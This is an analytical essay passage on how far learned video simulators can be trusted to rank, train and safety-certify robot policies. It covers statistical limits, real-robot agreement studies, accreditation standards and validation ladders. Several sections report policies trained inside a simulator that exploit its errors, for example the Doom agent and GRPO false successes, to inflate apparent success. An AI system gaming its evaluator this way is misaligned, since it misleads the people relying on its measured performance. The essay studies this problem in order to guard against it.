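### What five policies can establish

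Those correlations look very different, but five policies are too few to measure a correlation well. Fisher's approximation gives a rough margin of error. It first transforms the correlation:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

For n policies, the Fisher-transformed correlation z has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). With r = 0.978 and five policies, z is 2.25 and its standard error is 0.71, so the 95% interval for z runs from 0.86 to 3.64. This corresponds to a correlation between about 0.70 and 0.999. If the true correlation were 0.70, the simulator would often put policies in the wrong order.

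The same calculation gives an interval from about −0.70 to 0.96 for the lowest correlation, 0.483, and from 0.80 to 0.999 for the highest, 0.986. The intervals of even the best and worst simulators overlap, so the order of those in between means little. With eight policies the interval is much narrower, from 0.94 to 0.998 for a correlation of 0.989.

The formula also assumes that the policies are a random sample from a larger population with roughly bell-shaped success rates, but developers take whatever checkpoints they have, often from a single training run. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video models, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar checkpoints may misrank a policy that reaches new states. Fisher's interval doesn't account for that risk, so the real uncertainty is larger.

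Adding tasks instead of policies doesn't solve the problem. Three policies on 17 tasks give 51 pairs of simulated and real success rates, but a high correlation over those pairs doesn't show that the simulator ranks the policies correctly. If every policy does well on drawers and badly on stacking, a simulator could give all three policies the same score on each task and still have a high correlation, because it would correctly predict which tasks are harder.

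*BWM* reports a correlation of 0.908 between success rates in simulation and on a physical robot, but it compares them across tasks for a single policy. The correlation therefore shows how well the simulator predicts which tasks are hard, not whether it ranks policies correctly, although the paper lists rankings that match the hardware among its contributions. If the test covered all six of the paper's real tasks, the confidence interval around 0.908 is 0.37 to 0.99.

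### Agreement with real robots

The later version of WorldGym replaced LIBERO with real robots, and Quevedo and colleagues report a high correlation between simulated and real success rates (0.78, according to PaperNotes' summary of the paper). For one of the two robots, the comparison has the structure described above, with 17 tasks and three policies. A simulator that ranked three policies at random would get the order right one time in six.

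*Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) repeats this test with five other simulators and reduces the noise by running each policy three times from each starting image instead of once. It reports correlations over the 17 tasks for each policy separately, as well as over all 51 policy-task pairs. The separate correlations are an improvement because they show whether a simulator predicts how difficult the tasks are for each policy. But neither kind of correlation isolates the differences between policies.

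*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used more policies and far more runs. It compared simulator scores with RoboArena, a leaderboard of real-robot results from many scenes and tasks. Eight of the leaderboard's policies ran in a video simulator in 30-second rollouts, each starting from the first camera images of a RoboArena episode, and GPT-4o scored the videos. Across 4,186 rollouts, the simulator scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a Spearman correlation of 0.970 with the leaderboard. The evaluation took about 100 hours on one H100 processor.

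Two choices helped. The first was to run many rollouts, about 520 per policy. Jeon and colleagues found that the correlation rose with the number of trials, as expected. If a policy succeeds half the time, the standard error of its measured success rate is 16 percentage points over ten trials and about two over 520.

The second was the scoring rule. GPT-4o gave each video between 0 and 5 for progress, judging progress from the two fixed cameras and looking for simulator errors in the wrist camera's view. If a policy picked up the right object and the object then vanished, the policy kept its credit for the pickup. This is a sensible way to rank policies with an imperfect simulator. It also means that a high correlation is compatible with many videos that go wrong, so it is not evidence that individual rollouts are accurate. (A conference abstract, *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive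 Video World Models*, reports identical correlations for a pipeline named WorldArena. It appears to describe the same study, and should not be confused with the WorldArena benchmark.)

Runway's test of its own simulator, GWM-1, gave a similar result. *Accelerating robot policy evaluation* compares how eight policies performed in the simulator with their real results in RoboArena, and reports a Pearson correlation of 0.95. With eight policies, Fisher's approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.74 to 0.99. About ten people scored each of the 1,450 rollouts, so the correlation does not depend on a model judge.

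*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), by Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team, tested whether a simulator can predict how policies perform in new scenes. The team adapted the Veo 2 video generator to follow robot commands and show four camera views. It then ran eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, both in the simulator and on real two-armed robots. Each rollout lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it succeeded. The simulator ranked the policies accurately, and its success rates correlated strongly with the real ones but were lower.

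For the new scenes, the team used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small toy, a large toy or an unfamiliar object to handle, then built the same scenes in reality. The simulator predicted that the toys would harm the best policy's performance least, the cloth more and the unfamiliar object most. Tests on the real robot confirmed this, with an MMRV of 0.06. The Pearson correlation was 0.86, but with only four kinds of change its 95% interval includes zero. When the team compared five policies under each change, the predictions worked best for the cloth and toys. With unfamiliar objects, every policy did so badly that there was little difference between them to rank.

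The videos also showed why the policy failed. Told to pick up a pink brush, it went for a familiar banana instead. The team used the same method to look for dangerous behaviour and found, for example, that the policy closed a laptop with scissors lying on it and touched a person's hand while grabbing a block. The real robot did the same when the team recreated the scenes with props. These cases show that the simulator can find real hazards, but the team doesn't report how many it misses. A test engineer would need that figure before being reassured by a test that found no hazards.

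All the real-robot studies above compare totals, which can match even if the simulator is wrong about individual runs. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces WMBench, a benchmark that compares individual runs. It contains 2,989 real-robot recordings of eight tasks, and about half of the recordings come from policies that sometimes fail. A policy starts from the first image of a real episode and acts inside the simulator, and three people then compare the result with what happened on the real robot. They give 3 for the right outcome in a good video, 2 for the right outcome in a flawed video, 1 for the wrong outcome in a good video and 0 for the wrong outcome in a bad video.

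Ma and colleagues chained 324,000 short video segments, mostly from entries to a public competition, into full episodes. They conclude that following the actions over a long rollout matters more for testing policies than short-term realism does. Their own simulator beats the baselines by 14.9% on their main measure of agreement. Their scoring scale can be used to check individual outcomes, but an average score is hard to interpret. A simulator averages 2 if it always gets the outcome right in flawed videos, or if it gets two thirds of its runs perfect and the rest completely wrong. The researchers also removed recordings with ambiguous outcomes, where a simulator is most likely to be wrong.

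### Training against the simulator's errors

The policies in these studies were trained outside the simulator used to test them. When a policy is trained inside the simulator, the agreement between simulated and real rankings may disappear, because training raises the simulated success rate both by improving the policy and by exploiting errors in the simulator.

Choosing the policy with the highest simulated success rate can mislead even when the simulator's errors are random. Suppose 100 policies all actually succeed 50% of the time, and the simulator's error on each one is random with a standard deviation of five points. The policy with the highest simulated rate will appear to succeed about 62% of the time, and all of its apparent advantage will be error. Training is a more powerful search because it tries far more than 100 variations and starts each step from whatever scored well in the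 last one.

Suppose also that a simulator is accurate for ordinary grasps, which succeed 80% of the time, but shows a successful lift 95% of the time when the gripper closes just beside the fruit. None of the eight policies used to check the simulator ever closes its gripper there, so the correlation between simulated and real success rates is nearly perfect. A policy that trains in the simulator can close its gripper there by chance and learn to keep doing it. Its simulated success rate then rises from 80% to 95%, while its real success rate falls to zero.

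In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a learned simulator of the video game Doom, where the score is the number of steps the agent survives. When they turned down the randomness in the simulator's predictions, the agent survived an average of 2,086 steps in the simulator but only 193 in the game, about the same as an agent that moved at random. It had found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing. When they made the predictions more random, the agent scored lower in the simulator (918) but much higher in the game (1,092), presumably because a trick that depends on one particular prediction fails when the predictions vary.

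Researchers now often train robot policies with GRPO, which is sensitive to rare false successes. It runs a group of, say, eight rollouts from the same start and makes the actions in the better ones more likely. In the standard form, each rollout's weight is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four of eight rollouts succeed, each success gets a weight of 1, but if only one succeeds, it gets a weight of 2.65. On a hard task, that lone success may well be false. If a policy really succeeds 1% of the time and the simulator shows 5% of the policy's failures as successes, about five in six apparent successes are false.

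Davies and colleagues checked whether a policy trained by GRPO inside PrimeSim would learn to exploit the simulator. After 200 steps, its success rate had risen from 60.1% to 71.9% in PrimeSim and from 61.7% to 73.2% in LIBERO. The gains were almost the same (11.8 and 11.5 points), so there is no sign of exploitation. But they deliberately kept the training short, and exploitation may take longer to appear. Their scoring rule could also be exploited, because it counts a rollout as a success if the classifier accepts any single frame. If the classifier wrongly accepted one frame in 1,000 at random, a failed rollout of 200 frames would pass 18% of the time. They did not test the trained policy on a physical robot.

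*World-Gymnast* (2026) does include that last step. It trains policies inside WorldGym and then tests them on physical arms through AutoEval, which runs and resets the robots automatically. For evaluations in the simulator, a vision-language model judges each rollout five times and the majority verdict is used. This removes most random mistakes (if each judgment independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time), but not mistakes that all five judgments share.

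*WorldArena 2.0* (2026) turns this into a standard test. Evaluators adapt a learned simulator and a reward model to recorded trajectories, then freeze both. They train a policy by GRPO inside the learned simulator and measure its success in the hand-built one. Because freezing the learned simulator leaves its errors in place, the final score depends on both how accurate its predictions are and how easily the policy can exploit its errors. Recording the simulated success rate alongside the reference rate, as Davies and colleagues did, would help separate these effects, because if only the simulated rate rises, the policy is exploiting an error.

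### Remedies for exploitation

One remedy is to keep rollouts short, so that a policy has fewer steps in which to reach a situation the simulator gets wrong. *WoVR* (2026), a method for training robot policies in a video simulator, does this by starting rollouts from selected key frames, and *BWM* describes its purpose as reducing the build-up of error. But a policy can exploit an error in the simulated grasp just as easily in a short rollout as in a long one.

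WoVR also updates the simulator as the policy changes. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) similarly trains the simulator on near-successes and then feeds the policy's failures back into it. In the fruit example, the engineer would run the newly trained policy on the robot, record the gripper closing on nothing, and train the simulator on those recordings. The false lift would then stop earning a reward. This addresses the cause of the error because it adds data from the situations the policy now reaches. However, it requires some of the robot time that the simulator was supposed to save. Each round of training can also uncover a different error, so the developer has to keep checking until the simulated and real gains agree.

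A cheaper remedy reduces the reward wherever the simulator seems unsure. *MOPO* (2020), a method for learning from recorded data, trains the policy on

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

where r is the predicted reward, u is an estimate of the simulator's uncertainty and λ sets the size of the penalty. If an ensemble supplies u, actions on which its members disagree become less attractive. A large λ keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, which is safe but limits how much it can improve. With a small λ, the policy can still profit from errors, and errors that the whole ensemble shares carry hardly any penalty at all.

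### Whether acting on predictions helps

A simulator can rank policies correctly and still be useless to an agent that plans with it. When policies are ranked, the simulator's errors can average out over hundreds of rollouts, but a planner has to choose between a few actions in one situation. *World-in-World* (2025) and *WorldModelGym* therefore test simulators by having an agent plan with them. The agent uses the simulator to predict the results of several possible actions and picks one. It then takes that action in the environment, and the score depends on whether it completes its task.

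In the four environments of *World-in-World*, realistic video did not guarantee success, and how well a simulator followed the actions mattered more. Further training on recorded actions and observations helped more than starting from a better video generator. Giving the agent more computation to simulate before acting also improved its results substantially. The finding about realistic video fits the comparison of the driving simulators Vista and Epona. The benefit of extra computation is less obvious, because a longer search also gives the planner more chances to find an action that the simulator overrates. The improvement suggests that, in these environments and with that amount of search, considering more options helped more than false predictions hurt.

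A task score doesn't show which part of the system caused the result. If an agent fails, the simulator may have predicted wrongly, or the predictions may have been right but the model that scores them scored them badly. If the agent succeeds, it might have done so without the simulator. A fair test therefore also runs the same agent with the simulator switched off, and ideally with a perfect simulator, to measure how much the agent could gain from better predictions. Reliably detecting a rise in success from 50% to 55% takes about 1,600 runs in each condition, which is practical in a hand-built simulator but very slow on a robot.

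Few benchmarks compare how a simulator ranks policies with how those policies rank in reality. A survey of 160 benchmarks found that only a small number could show whether prediction helps an agent. Benchmarks that score only the generated video can't show this, because they don't test the predictions in use.

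## How much evidence each use requires

An engineer who wants to discard the worst of ten policies can tolerate simulator errors that would be unacceptable in a safety test. Simulation engineers therefore judge a simulator against a declared use and state its limits in advance. They developed these methods for hand-built simulators, and several of the underlying assumptions don't hold for learned ones.

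### How engineers accredit simulators

To be accredited for a declared use, a simulator only has to be realistic enough for that use, not as realistic as possible, as Oefinger and colleagues explain.

EU vehicle law applies this idea to virtual tests of car parts. The annex *Conditions for the use of virtual testing methods* requires a description of the test that includes its purpose, the model of the structure, the boundary conditions and the assumed loads. The manufacturer must also supply the mathematical model. For a towing bracket, an inspector could see how the model attaches the bracket to the car and how much pulling force it applies, and object if either was unrealistic.

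Euro NCAP (2025), which rates the safety of new cars, adds a physical check. A manufacturer compares its simulation with its own physical tests, then uses it to predict results for a grid of test cases. Euro NCAP picks some cases at random, obtains the simulated data for them and runs the same tests with a real car. Checking 20 random cases would expose at least one error 88% of the time if the simulation were wrong in 10% of cases, but only 18% of the time if it were wrong in 1%.

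The practice of stating limits in advance owes much to ISO 21448, the standard on safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It deals with hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when a camera works as designed but misses a pedestrian against a low sun. Oefinger and colleagues draw on SOTIF and related standards for the principle that developers must state the conditions under which they claim a system behaves safely, and treat everything outside them as a known source of risk. A related standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), helps developers meet SOTIF's objectives on limited-access highways. Developers who follow it divide test cases between simulation, closed tracks and public roads.

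### Rules on virtual testing in 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must ensure that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria. They must also demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, so they can't rely on simulation alone.

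The rules consist of two parallel instruments. Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* explains that UN Regulation No. 185 is binding in places that require approval before sale, such as the EU and Japan. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a technical standard, and the US, China and Canada each decide whether to write it into their own law. Under both, the manufacturer must submit a safety case, a documented argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that the rules take effect in January 2027, whereas WAM expected them to enter into force about a month after adoption.

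Some details were still under discussion shortly before the vote. The entry *ADS* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, summarizes a June proposal to make manufacturers document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. Another entry, *Introduction of Virtual Testing*, covers a May workshop on using virtual tests more widely in vehicle regulation. The workshop's participants still had to agree on how to treat uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility.

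The EU already had its own rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which includes a part on judging the credibility of virtual toolchains for automated driving. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began to lift the limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each type of driverless vehicle, starting with automated valet parking, but left the part on virtual toolchains unchanged.

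ISO has since added a method for judging the test environment itself. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* describes ISO/PAS 34506:2026, which qualifies a virtual test environment by how it performs, how people developed it and how they use it. Manufacturers can use the result to support an application under Regulation 185, but they must still meet the regulation's own requirements.

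### Assumptions that a learned simulator breaks

All these procedures assume that the simulator can be compared with an independent ground truth. For a generative simulator, this is possible only for a sample of its predictions. Simulators that rebuild a recorded street in three dimensions are an intermediate case. Oefinger and colleagues note that these simulators differ from reality mainly in appearance, and developers can partly measure that difference against the original recording.

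Accreditors also expect a model they can inspect. The manufacturer of the towing bracket can hand over equations and loads, but the developer of a video simulator can hand over only the network's weights and its training data.

The limits of a learned simulator are also harder to state than those of an automated car. Engineers specify where the car may operate by listing roads, speeds and weather. A learned simulator's boundary depends on which combinations of scenes and actions were common in the training data, so Oefinger and colleagues call it statistical. For example, a list of approved kitchens would not show that off-centre grasps were rare in the training data for all of them.

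Evidence about a learned simulator may also become outdated quickly. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns against presuming that evidence for one configuration of a robot system remains valid after a material change. An engineer who replaces the tyre model in a hand-built simulator can usually leave the camera model alone, whereas further training of a network can change any of its predictions. Some of the remedies for exploitation require the developer to keep retraining the simulator as the policy improves, and each retrained version needs to be validated again.

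Finally, a test provides less evidence if the simulator and the policy share weaknesses. According to the safety survey by Wang and colleagues, the value of a simulated evaluation depends on whether the evaluator is sufficiently independent of the system under test. If the policy and the simulator both learned from the same successful demonstrations, their training data contained no failures. The policy may then close the gripper beside the fruit, and the simulator may still show the fruit being lifted.

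### The Munich ladder

Oefinger and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich, adapted these practices to learned simulators that test policies. They proposed five levels, and a simulator must satisfy each level before it can qualify for the next.

| Munich level | Claim | Required evidence |
|---|---|---|
| L0, generation quality | None, since the world only looks plausible | Visual quality and stability over time |
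| L1, action-robust | Different actions produce correspondingly different rollouts | Rollouts that vary systematically with the commands |
| L2, envelope-declared | Results are valid within a declared operating envelope and horizon | The declared limits, bounded drift, and a way to detect and refuse inputs outside the limits |
| L3, failure-attributable | People can detect failures at and beyond the limits and trace them to the simulator or the policy | Known signs of such failures, and a procedure for separating the two causes |
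| L4, verdict-transfer-validated | Within the envelope, policies that do well in simulation do well in reality | A measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes |

L1 is easy to pass. In the Munich team's driving test, Vista passed by matching the commanded manoeuvre significantly more often than chance, even though it made the wrong one two-thirds of the time. Agreement with real behaviour is not required until L2.

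L3 covers cases where the cause of a failure is unclear. If a rollout ends with a lemon on the floor, the policy may have opened the gripper too early, or the simulator may have wrongly shown the lemon slipping. An engineer who can't tell the difference may spend a week retraining a policy that wasn't at fault. Oefinger and colleagues suggest calibrating the procedure on records of real failures, such as occasions when an automated car handed control back to its driver. Results from outside the envelope still don't count as evidence at L3, but failures there are no longer hidden.

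The evidence for Vista and Epona stops partway through L2. The team measured their horizons but did not test whether they match a real car's dynamics or can reject unfamiliar inputs. More computation would not fill these gaps, which require new methods and real-world data.

Self-driving developers have published some tests of their own. Arai and colleagues at the Japanese company Turing released scores for how well their simulator Terra follows driving commands, but these scores do not measure whether its predictions match what a real car does when given the same commands.

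Wayve, a British developer, contributed to ISO/PAS 34506. Wayve's policy lead, Daniel Quirke, told Highways News that simulation is central to any credible safety case and that he hopes the standard will "develop further to cover the latest advances in simulation methods", which suggests that it does not yet fully cover the newest simulators. Contributing to the standard also does not show that Wayve has published results that meet it.

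### A separate scale from Nanjing

In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026), Yu, Zhang and colleagues, based mainly at Nanjing University, propose another scale that starts at L0. They use it to sort the evidence that papers report.

| Nanjing level | Question |
|---|---|
| L0 | Does the output look realistic? |
| L1 | Does it match held-out recordings? |
| L2 | Does it fit the instruction and the scene? |
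| L3 | Does it obey intuitive physics? |
| L4 | Does changing the action cause the correct change in the outcome? |
| L5 | Does the model predict success, reward or progress accurately? |
| L6 | Does it evaluate and rank policies as reality does? |
| L7 | Does using it improve plans or policies? |

The same label means different things on the two scales. Munich L4 requires agreement between simulated and real results, which is close to Nanjing L6. Nanjing L4 is nearer to Munich L1, though stricter, because the change has to be correct as well as different. Nanjing L7 has no Munich counterpart, and the Nanjing scale has no level for refusing unfamiliar inputs or tracing failures.

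A simulator does not have to pass the Nanjing levels in order. A latent-dynamics model that produces no images can fail at L0 and still help a planner at L7. Yu and colleagues recommend judging a model against a declared set of policies and outcomes, much as accreditors judge a simulator against its intended use. The more policies and outcomes are declared, the fewer errors are acceptable.

They used the scale to sort roughly 40 papers that use world models to train policies, test them or generate data for them. Many reported only how closely the video matched recordings (L1) and how well the final policy did (L7). In those papers, a good policy might result from the reward model or the choice of training data rather than the simulator. Only about a dozen papers compared policy rankings (L6).

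Almost none of the papers measured what Yu and colleagues call the exploitability gap, the difference between predicted and real performance for a policy or plan optimized against the model. The Doom agent that learned to exploit its simulator had a very large gap, while the policy trained in PrimeSim had almost none.

### Objections to the Munich ladder

L4 requires real trials, which developers use simulators to avoid. The trials can still be worthwhile if their results serve many later tests. Suppose a team runs eight policies 100 times each on a robot and finds that the simulator agrees with the results. If it then compares 50 later versions in simulation instead of running each one 100 times on the robot, the 800 real runs have saved 5,000. This works only while later versions behave like the first eight, so the team also needs occasional random checks like Euro NCAP's. In driving, the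 new UN rules require real-world trials anyway, and a developer could use some of them to validate the simulator. Neither approach helps with actions that are too dangerous to try, for which a correlation measured on ordinary runs is weak evidence.

The order of the levels is also open to question. Oefinger and colleagues derived them from first principles and by analogy with older practice, and have not finished testing whether they are sufficient, distinct and correctly ordered. A simulator might rank policies in the same order as tests on a real robot but have no way to refuse an unfamiliar scene. It would have the correlation that L4 requires and still be rated L1. This strictness makes sense, because without declared limits users cannot tell where the correlation stops holding.

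Even L4 is not enough for every decision. A correlation does not show whether the success rates themselves are right, so an approval that requires a 90% success rate needs a separate limit on the error in that rate. The ladder also has no level for policies trained inside the simulator, where the exploitability gap matters most.

L2 is difficult in practice because, as Oefinger and colleagues report, no general method yet exists for defining the envelope and reliably detecting departures from it across different kinds of robot. Conformal bounds and ensemble disagreement are candidates, with the weaknesses described earlier, but even an imperfect detector helps. Suppose 200 of 1,000 rollouts leave the envelope, and a detector rejects 90% of them and 5% of the others. It accepts 780 rollouts, of which 20 are outside the envelope, so the share outside falls from 20% to 2.6%.

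A team can also enforce part of the envelope by hand, for example by using the simulator for only one factory cell with fixed lighting and a fixed list of fruit. The team then needs to detect only unfamiliar actions and arrangements. This may still not be enough for a safety approval, since the 20 undetected rollouts could include the ones in which someone gets hurt.

### One simulator in three uses

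Consider a video simulator of a robot arm that packs fruit beside a human worker. A team might use it to plan the arm's next movement, to choose between versions of a policy, or to support a safety approval. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Requirement | Planning one second ahead | Choosing between policy versions | Supporting a safety approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to actions | Separates similar commands from the same start | Correct for the actions each version chooses | Correct for clumsy and harmful actions too |
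| Robustness | The scenes where the robot works | Those scenes, for every version under test | The whole declared envelope, with refusal outside it |
| Reliability | About one second | A whole packing run in closed loop | A whole run, including rare outcomes |
| Verifiability | The next camera image checks the last prediction | A sample of real runs for each version | An independent assessor can repeat the checks on a frozen version |

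**Planning.** A robot uses the simulator to compare 50 possible movements, carries out the start of the best one, takes a new picture and plans again. Because it replans so often, errors in predictions a minute ahead do not matter, but the simulator has to predict how the result of a grasp two centimetres to the left differs from that of one on target. To test this, the team can run five candidate movements on the real arm from each of 40 starting positions and count how often the simulator gives the highest score to the movement that worked best.

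The team also has to test the movements that the planner selects. If the simulator predicts success for 90 of 100 selected grasps and only 60 succeed on the real robot, the exploitability gap is 30 points. Running the robot without the simulator shows whether planning helps. The robot can take a new picture and retry after a missed grasp, but it can't undo the damage if it crushes a peach, so the gripper should have a force limit that does not depend on the simulator.

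**Choosing a version.** The simulated success rates may all be too high, as long as the error is about the same for each version. The team can check this by comparing simulated and real rankings of earlier versions, including pairs whose real success rates are close. A small sample of real runs from each new version would show whether it chooses actions that the simulator handles badly. The team should also report refusals separately, because a comparison is unfair if the simulator refuses 30% of one version's rollouts and 5% of another's.

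Using the simulator to choose finalists can greatly reduce the number of runs needed on the robot. Distinguishing a real success rate of 70% from one of 80% takes about 290 runs per version, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing all six versions on the robot would take about 1,740 runs, whereas testing two finalists would take about 580. If the simulator selects poor finalists, the real test will show this, but it won't show whether one of the four discarded versions was better.

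**Safety approval.** Suppose the team wants to show with 95% confidence that the arm strikes the worker's hand in fewer than one packing run in 10,000. With real trials alone, the team would need about 30,000 runs without a strike, which would take 1,000 hours at two minutes per run.

The same number of simulated runs supports the claim only if the simulator shows every strike that would really happen. If it shows half of them, the limit rises to one run in 5,000. The team can estimate this share by staging strikes with a dummy hand and replaying the same commands in the simulator. If the simulator reproduces all 20 staged strikes, it probably shows at least 86% of strikes of that kind. The estimate covers only the kinds of strike that the team staged.

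False alarms are also a problem. A simulator that invents a strike once in 1,000 runs would produce about 30 false strikes in the whole test. Without the tracing procedure that Munich L3 requires, the team could not safely dismiss them, because a real hazard might be among them. An independent assessor would also need access to the simulator, the robot and the failure records. The team would have to repeat the validation after retraining the simulator.

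Using a learned simulator to find hazards is safer than using it to rule them out, because a team can confirm a predicted hazard with one real run, as Google DeepMind's team did with the laptop and the scissors. For now, the fruit-packing team could use its simulator to choose which safety tests to run on the real arm, but it would still have to run those tests.
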